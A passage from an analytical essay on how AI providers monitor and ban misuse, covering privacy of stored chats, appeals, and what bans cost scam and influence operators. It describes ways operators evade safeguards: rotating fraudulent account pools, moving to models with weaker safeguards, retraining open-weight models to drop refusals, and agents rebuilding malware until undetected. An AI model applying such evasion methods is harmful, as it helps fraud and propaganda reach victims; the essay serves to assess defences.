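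In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) describes a copyright case in which a US court ordered OpenAI to give the opposing lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Stored conversations could also reach the police, a government or a hacker. Christakis also discusses "reverse-prompt" warrants, which demand the identity of anyone who entered a given prompt. A provider that can search all its accounts for a propaganda template has the technical means to answer such a warrant, and could also search for people who asked about a protest.

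Zero retention also doesn't help the many people on ordinary consumer plans. A study described by the privacy association IAPP found that every consumer AI provider it examined kept some way for people to read users' conversations. One provider could keep reviewed chats for up to three years after the user had deleted them.

The board of EU data protection authorities accepts that monitoring can be lawful and gives threat detection as an example of a legitimate interest (EDPB, 2024). A company must still show that the processing serves this interest and that no less intrusive method would work, and it must weigh the interest against people's rights. If OpenAI's system detects misuse just as well as a system that stores data staff can read, it becomes harder to argue that the more intrusive system is necessary. Neither company has published a comparison of the share of misuse it detects with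 and without staff access.

The detector in *Magnet* reduces each session to a row of digits. As another compromise, a provider could keep those digits for months and delete the conversations. But a web developer would then have trouble proving that a row of ones described legitimate work.

Some customers do the monitoring themselves. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) describes how this works for GPT@EC, an AI tool for EU staff. The cloud provider's abuse monitoring is off, and software on the institution's own premises scans every request and answer. The provider therefore has nothing in the cloud to search later.

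Before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account over worrying interactions but had not told the police. The attacker got round the ban with a second account, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. Canada's privacy commissioner, speaking about an investigation into the training of ChatGPT, said the case raised a separate question about companies' duty to disclose risks. The investigation had found fault with OpenAI's retention practices, among other things, but did not concern misuse monitoring. In the United States, the duty to report users to the police is also unsettled, and Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union expects more lawsuits over it, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

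### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is 11% of appeals and about 0.4% of bans.

Neither percentage is a false-positive rate, because calculating one would require the number of honest accounts, which Anthropic doesn't give. Many honest people may never appeal, some dishonest people do, and probably nobody appeals the bans on fake accounts in a reseller's pool. Most of the bans may have been unrelated to fraud or propaganda, since Anthropic also bans people for creating accounts in countries it doesn't serve.

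Anthropic lets banned users appeal through a form, and its safety staff can investigate further. OpenAI says it may give users details of its decision and the reasons for it, and lets them appeal by email or through its support service. Detailed reasons help an honest agency explain its work, but scammers can also learn from them what to change. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can't look up the conversation, so a customer who wants to prove an alert was wrong may have to give OpenAI the content the system was meant to keep private.

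### Returning after a ban

Banned operators often return under another account. The Bangladeshi operator had already rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expected more. In the best-documented case, operators affiliated with Alibaba, which has far more money than most scammers, were copying Claude's abilities through a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the pool, they quickly moved their traffic to a second one.

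A large number of bans is weak evidence of success. Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, when it reported 1.45 million bans. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection, or the same people opening more accounts. The Bangladeshi operator alone could account for 29 bans.

Operators can also move to another model. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic doesn't say whether the Kenyan operator moved to Claude after a ban by OpenAI or had been using both services all along.

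### Models that no provider can watch

An operator can avoid AI providers' bans by running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers needed to run it, because there is then no account to close. Developers can train such a model to refuse harmful requests, but the operator controls the software around the model and can retrain it.

Running one may not be very difficult. The dating network needed only about two short messages a second from Claude on average, so a mid-sized model on a few graphics processors could probably keep up. The operator would still need people who could maintain the system, and the conversations might be less convincing.

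Some operators keep using commercial models even when they have alternatives. OpenAI says that China's strategy for covert online operations favours local Chinese models, yet both Chinese groups in its June report used ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't know why. Better writing, convenience or habit could explain it, and in each case a ban would hinder the operators somewhat. But investigators find operators who use ChatGPT much more easily than those who don't, so we can't tell from these cases how many have already stopped using it.

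No provider has published data on displacement. A useful study would follow a set of banned operators and record how many returned, how soon, on which model, and how much they then produced. Without such data, a provider that sees less misuse can't tell whether operators have stopped, gone elsewhere or become better at hiding.

### What a ban costs an operator

Even if every operator eventually returns, a ban can still take away income. A simple estimate is:

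income per day = (daily takings × days before the ban − cost of a new account) ÷ (days before the ban + days to restart)

Suppose a scam earns $300 a day, a new account costs $100, and the operator needs a day to restart after a ban. If the provider takes 30 days to ban each account, the operator still averages $287 a day. If it takes two days, the average falls to $167, and if it takes eight hours, the average is zero. In this example, a provider that takes a month to act barely affects the scam, however many accounts it bans. But acting sooner means acting on less evidence, which usually leads to more false alarms.

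Agents may make it cheaper to return after a ban. If automation cut the price of an account to $5 and the restart time to an hour, a ban every two days would leave the operator with $291 a day. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. That case involved hacking, but an operator could use the same kind of loop to replace banned accounts.

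A ban by an AI provider leaves most of a campaign intact, because the operator keeps the list of victims, the memory file and the social media accounts. A ban by the social platform can erase a following that took months to gather, and a bank can freeze the money. Both are harder to replace than access to a model.

Some evidence suggests that obstacles work. Zhipu abandoned its first-choice model. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but never got access. People who buy cheap access from unofficial resellers also take a risk. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted "Claude" that was a different model, and its software stole customers' passwords. These cases show that operators can lose access to the models they want or pay for something worse, but none shows that a scam or influence operation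 ended.

Sharing information can make a ban harder to get around, because the operator has to replace several things at once. For example, once other companies had the hosting identifier for the 70 fake news sites, the agency would have had to move the sites as well as switch to another model. Anthropic doesn't report whether the agency moved the sites, or whether they kept publishing without Claude.
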